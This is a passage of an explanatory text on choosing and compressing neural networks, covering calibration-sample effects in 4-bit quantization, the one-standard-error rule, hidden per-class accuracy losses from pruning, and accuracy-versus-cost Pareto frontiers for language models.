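Singh compared two ways of rounding weights to 4 bits, GPTQ and AWQ. Each method uses a sample of text to decide how to round, so Singh repeated the rounding with five samples for each of four language models and scored the results on two tests. In five of the eight combinations of model and test, which method did better depended on the sample. Ranking the methods by their average over the five samples was usually much more stable. On one test, accuracy varied more with the choice of sample than with the choice of questions.

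Scoring needs the same control. In another of Singh's checks, changing only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text raised the model's score on school mathematics from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent.

A designer who picks the smallest network that passes tends to pick one that passed partly by luck. The final check tests that network once on fresh images, which removes the advantage luck gave it and guards against the kind of search that Domingos blamed for overfitting.

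### The one-standard-error rule

Statisticians can compare many sizes at once using the one-standard-error rule, under which they choose the simplest model whose estimated error is within one standard error of the lowest. *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022) traces the rule to work on regression trees by Breiman and colleagues in 1984. The estimates usually come from cross-validation. A model's standard error is then the standard deviation of its errors across the parts of the data, divided by the square root of the number of parts.

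Suppose a network with 1,000 hidden units has errors of 4.4, 4.9, 4.6, 5.0 and 4.6 per cent on five parts of the data, an average of 4.7. The standard deviation is 0.245, so the standard error is 0.245/√5 = 0.11. If networks with 500 and 100 units average 4.78 and 5.00 per cent, the one-standard-error rule selects the one with 500, because only its error is below 4.7 + 0.11 = 4.81.

The rule does not consider how much a loss matters. If the same comparison had a standard error of 0.4, the limit would be 5.1 per cent and the rule would select 100 units. The designer would accept a larger loss because the evidence was noisier.

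The standard error can be unreliable, since the networks trained for different parts share most of their training data. In simulations, *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (2021) found that it could be 50 to 100 per cent too high or too low. In linear regression, the rule was usually better at identifying the relevant variables when there were only a few, but it often predicted worse. On Boston house price data, the model with the lowest cross-validation error predicted better than the rule's choice in 52 to 57 per cent of random splits.

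The original rule also ignores that all the candidates share the same data, which paired versions correct. *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) applied both versions to nuclear measurements to decide how many resonances, or peaks, to fit. The original rule selected far too few, while the paired version came close to the true number. In *When to Repeat a Biomarker Test?* (2026), the simplest model within one paired standard error of the best was the one that had generated the data in 184 of 200 simulated data sets. The aim in both studies was to find the true model rather than to limit the loss of accuracy. For choosing a network's size, the rule is a quick way to shorten the list of candidates, and a stated tolerance should decide between those that remain.

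### Losses that an average hides

A drop in average accuracy that is within the tolerance can still be serious for some images. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 test images show a 7 with a crossbar, and that only the large network is right on 25 of these and only the small network is right on 5. On the other 9,900 images the counts are 90 and 80, which gives the same totals of 115 and 85. The small network is 20 points worse on crossed sevens and 0.1 points worse on everything else.

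Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 ImageNet networks at each level of pruning and counted the classes, out of 1,000, whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than average.

| Compression | Average accuracy | Classes with a significant shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 |
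| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 |
| Rounded to 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 |

With 1,000 tests at the usual 5 per cent level, about 50 classes would appear to shift by chance, so the count at 30 per cent pruning is little evidence of real shifts. The count at 50 per cent is much stronger evidence, although the average fell by only 0.8 points. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger than the gains.

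Hooker and colleagues also identified the images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned ones. In a sample, people judged that 44 per cent of these images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9 per cent of other images. But 20 per cent of these images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9 per cent of the others, so poor labels account for part of the apparent damage.

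The gap in accuracy between two networks can widen on data that differ from the training data. Removing 90 per cent of the weights reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5 per cent of its original value. On artificially corrupted photographs, Hooker and colleagues found that the loss relative to the unpruned network ranged from 8 per cent for changes in brightness to 40 per cent for a kind of speckled noise. A designer who expects poor photographs should therefore include them in the test and set a tolerance for the loss of accuracy on them.

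In language models, an overall score can also hide a drop on one task. Kübler and colleagues tested a model with 8 billion parameters after rounding its weights to 8 bits, and its score over all the questions fell by 0.11 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). A test for a drop in at least one of the six tasks gave p = 0.014. That is weak evidence, given how many models they tested, but it is a reason to look at the tasks separately. In *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), small language models with heavily rounded weights could still write rare words that they could no longer define.

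Accuracy also doesn't measure calibration, which is how well a network's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose a post office accepts any reading to which the network gives at least 99 per cent probability and sends the rest to a clerk. The large network might reach this level on 8,000 images and get 40 of them wrong, while the small one reaches it on 9,000 and gets 270 wrong. The small network would then let through almost seven times as many errors, even though their overall accuracies could be 95.3 and 95.0 per cent. Dividing the small network's outputs by a temperature, as in distillation, can often correct its confidence without changing any answer, but the designer has to check its calibration first.

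Later reuse carries a similar risk, because a smaller network that is within tolerance on one task may not be on another. One of Lian and colleagues' 3-bit models lost little on general tests but most of its score on a mathematics competition. If other people will adapt the network to their own tasks, the designer should adapt both the large and small networks to at least a few likely tasks and compare the results.

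### Plotting accuracy against cost

A designer with many candidates can plot each one's score against its cost. A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model scores at least as high for less money or higher for the same money. Every other model is a poor choice on those two measures, whatever the tolerance.

The testing company Artificial Analysis draws such plots for language models. The score is its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and the cost is the average price of completing one of its tasks. The table gives eight points from the company's *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) and *Meta*, its page on Meta's models. The words in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers.

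| Model | Score | Cost per task | On the frontier of these eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder (max) | 44 | $6.95 | Yes |
| Muse Wonder (high) | 41 | $4.56 | Yes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 37 | $2.39 | Yes |
| Muse Ember (max) | 36 | $0.14 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | 36 | $0.41 | No |
| Muse Ember (xhigh) | 34 | $0.12 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max) | 33 | $0.60 | No |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28 | $0.58 | No |

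The designer subtracts the tolerance from the best score on the plot and chooses the cheapest model that scores at least that much. With a tolerance of 3 points, the minimum score is 41 and the choice is Muse Wonder at its lower setting, which saves about a third of the cost. With a tolerance of 8 points, the choice is Muse Ember, at a fiftieth of the cost. Muse Spark 1.3 is also on the frontier, but it costs 17 times as much as Ember for one extra point, which may be noise. A frontier drawn without error bars can include models that score higher than cheaper ones only by chance.

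A combined score is also an average, so two models with the same score can differ on individual tests. Muse Ember and Claude Haiku 5.5 both score 36, but Ember answered 21.1 per cent of a set of knowledge questions correctly and Haiku 34.7 per cent. The two are therefore not equal for someone who needs a model that knows facts. On two coding tests, Ember led on one by 40.9 to 32.8 per cent and trailed on the other by 27.2 to 34.9.

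Neither axis shows how many parameters a model has. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) calls Ember the company's smallest model, but price and score would not establish even that ranking. Wonder and Ember each appear twice in the table with the same weights, because more reasoning raises both the score and the cost. Ember and Haiku have the same prices for ordinary input and output, but Haiku costs almost three times as much per task. Artificial Analysis attributes this to Ember's lower price for repeated input and to its writing about a third as many tokens.

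Among models whose sizes are published, a smaller one can outscore a larger one. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Artificial Analysis ranked a DeepSeek model with 304 billion parameters above MiniMax M3, which has 428 billion. Artificial Analysis (2026) also plots a frontier of score against active parameters for models with published weights, which is closer to the comparison that the principle of parsimony describes.
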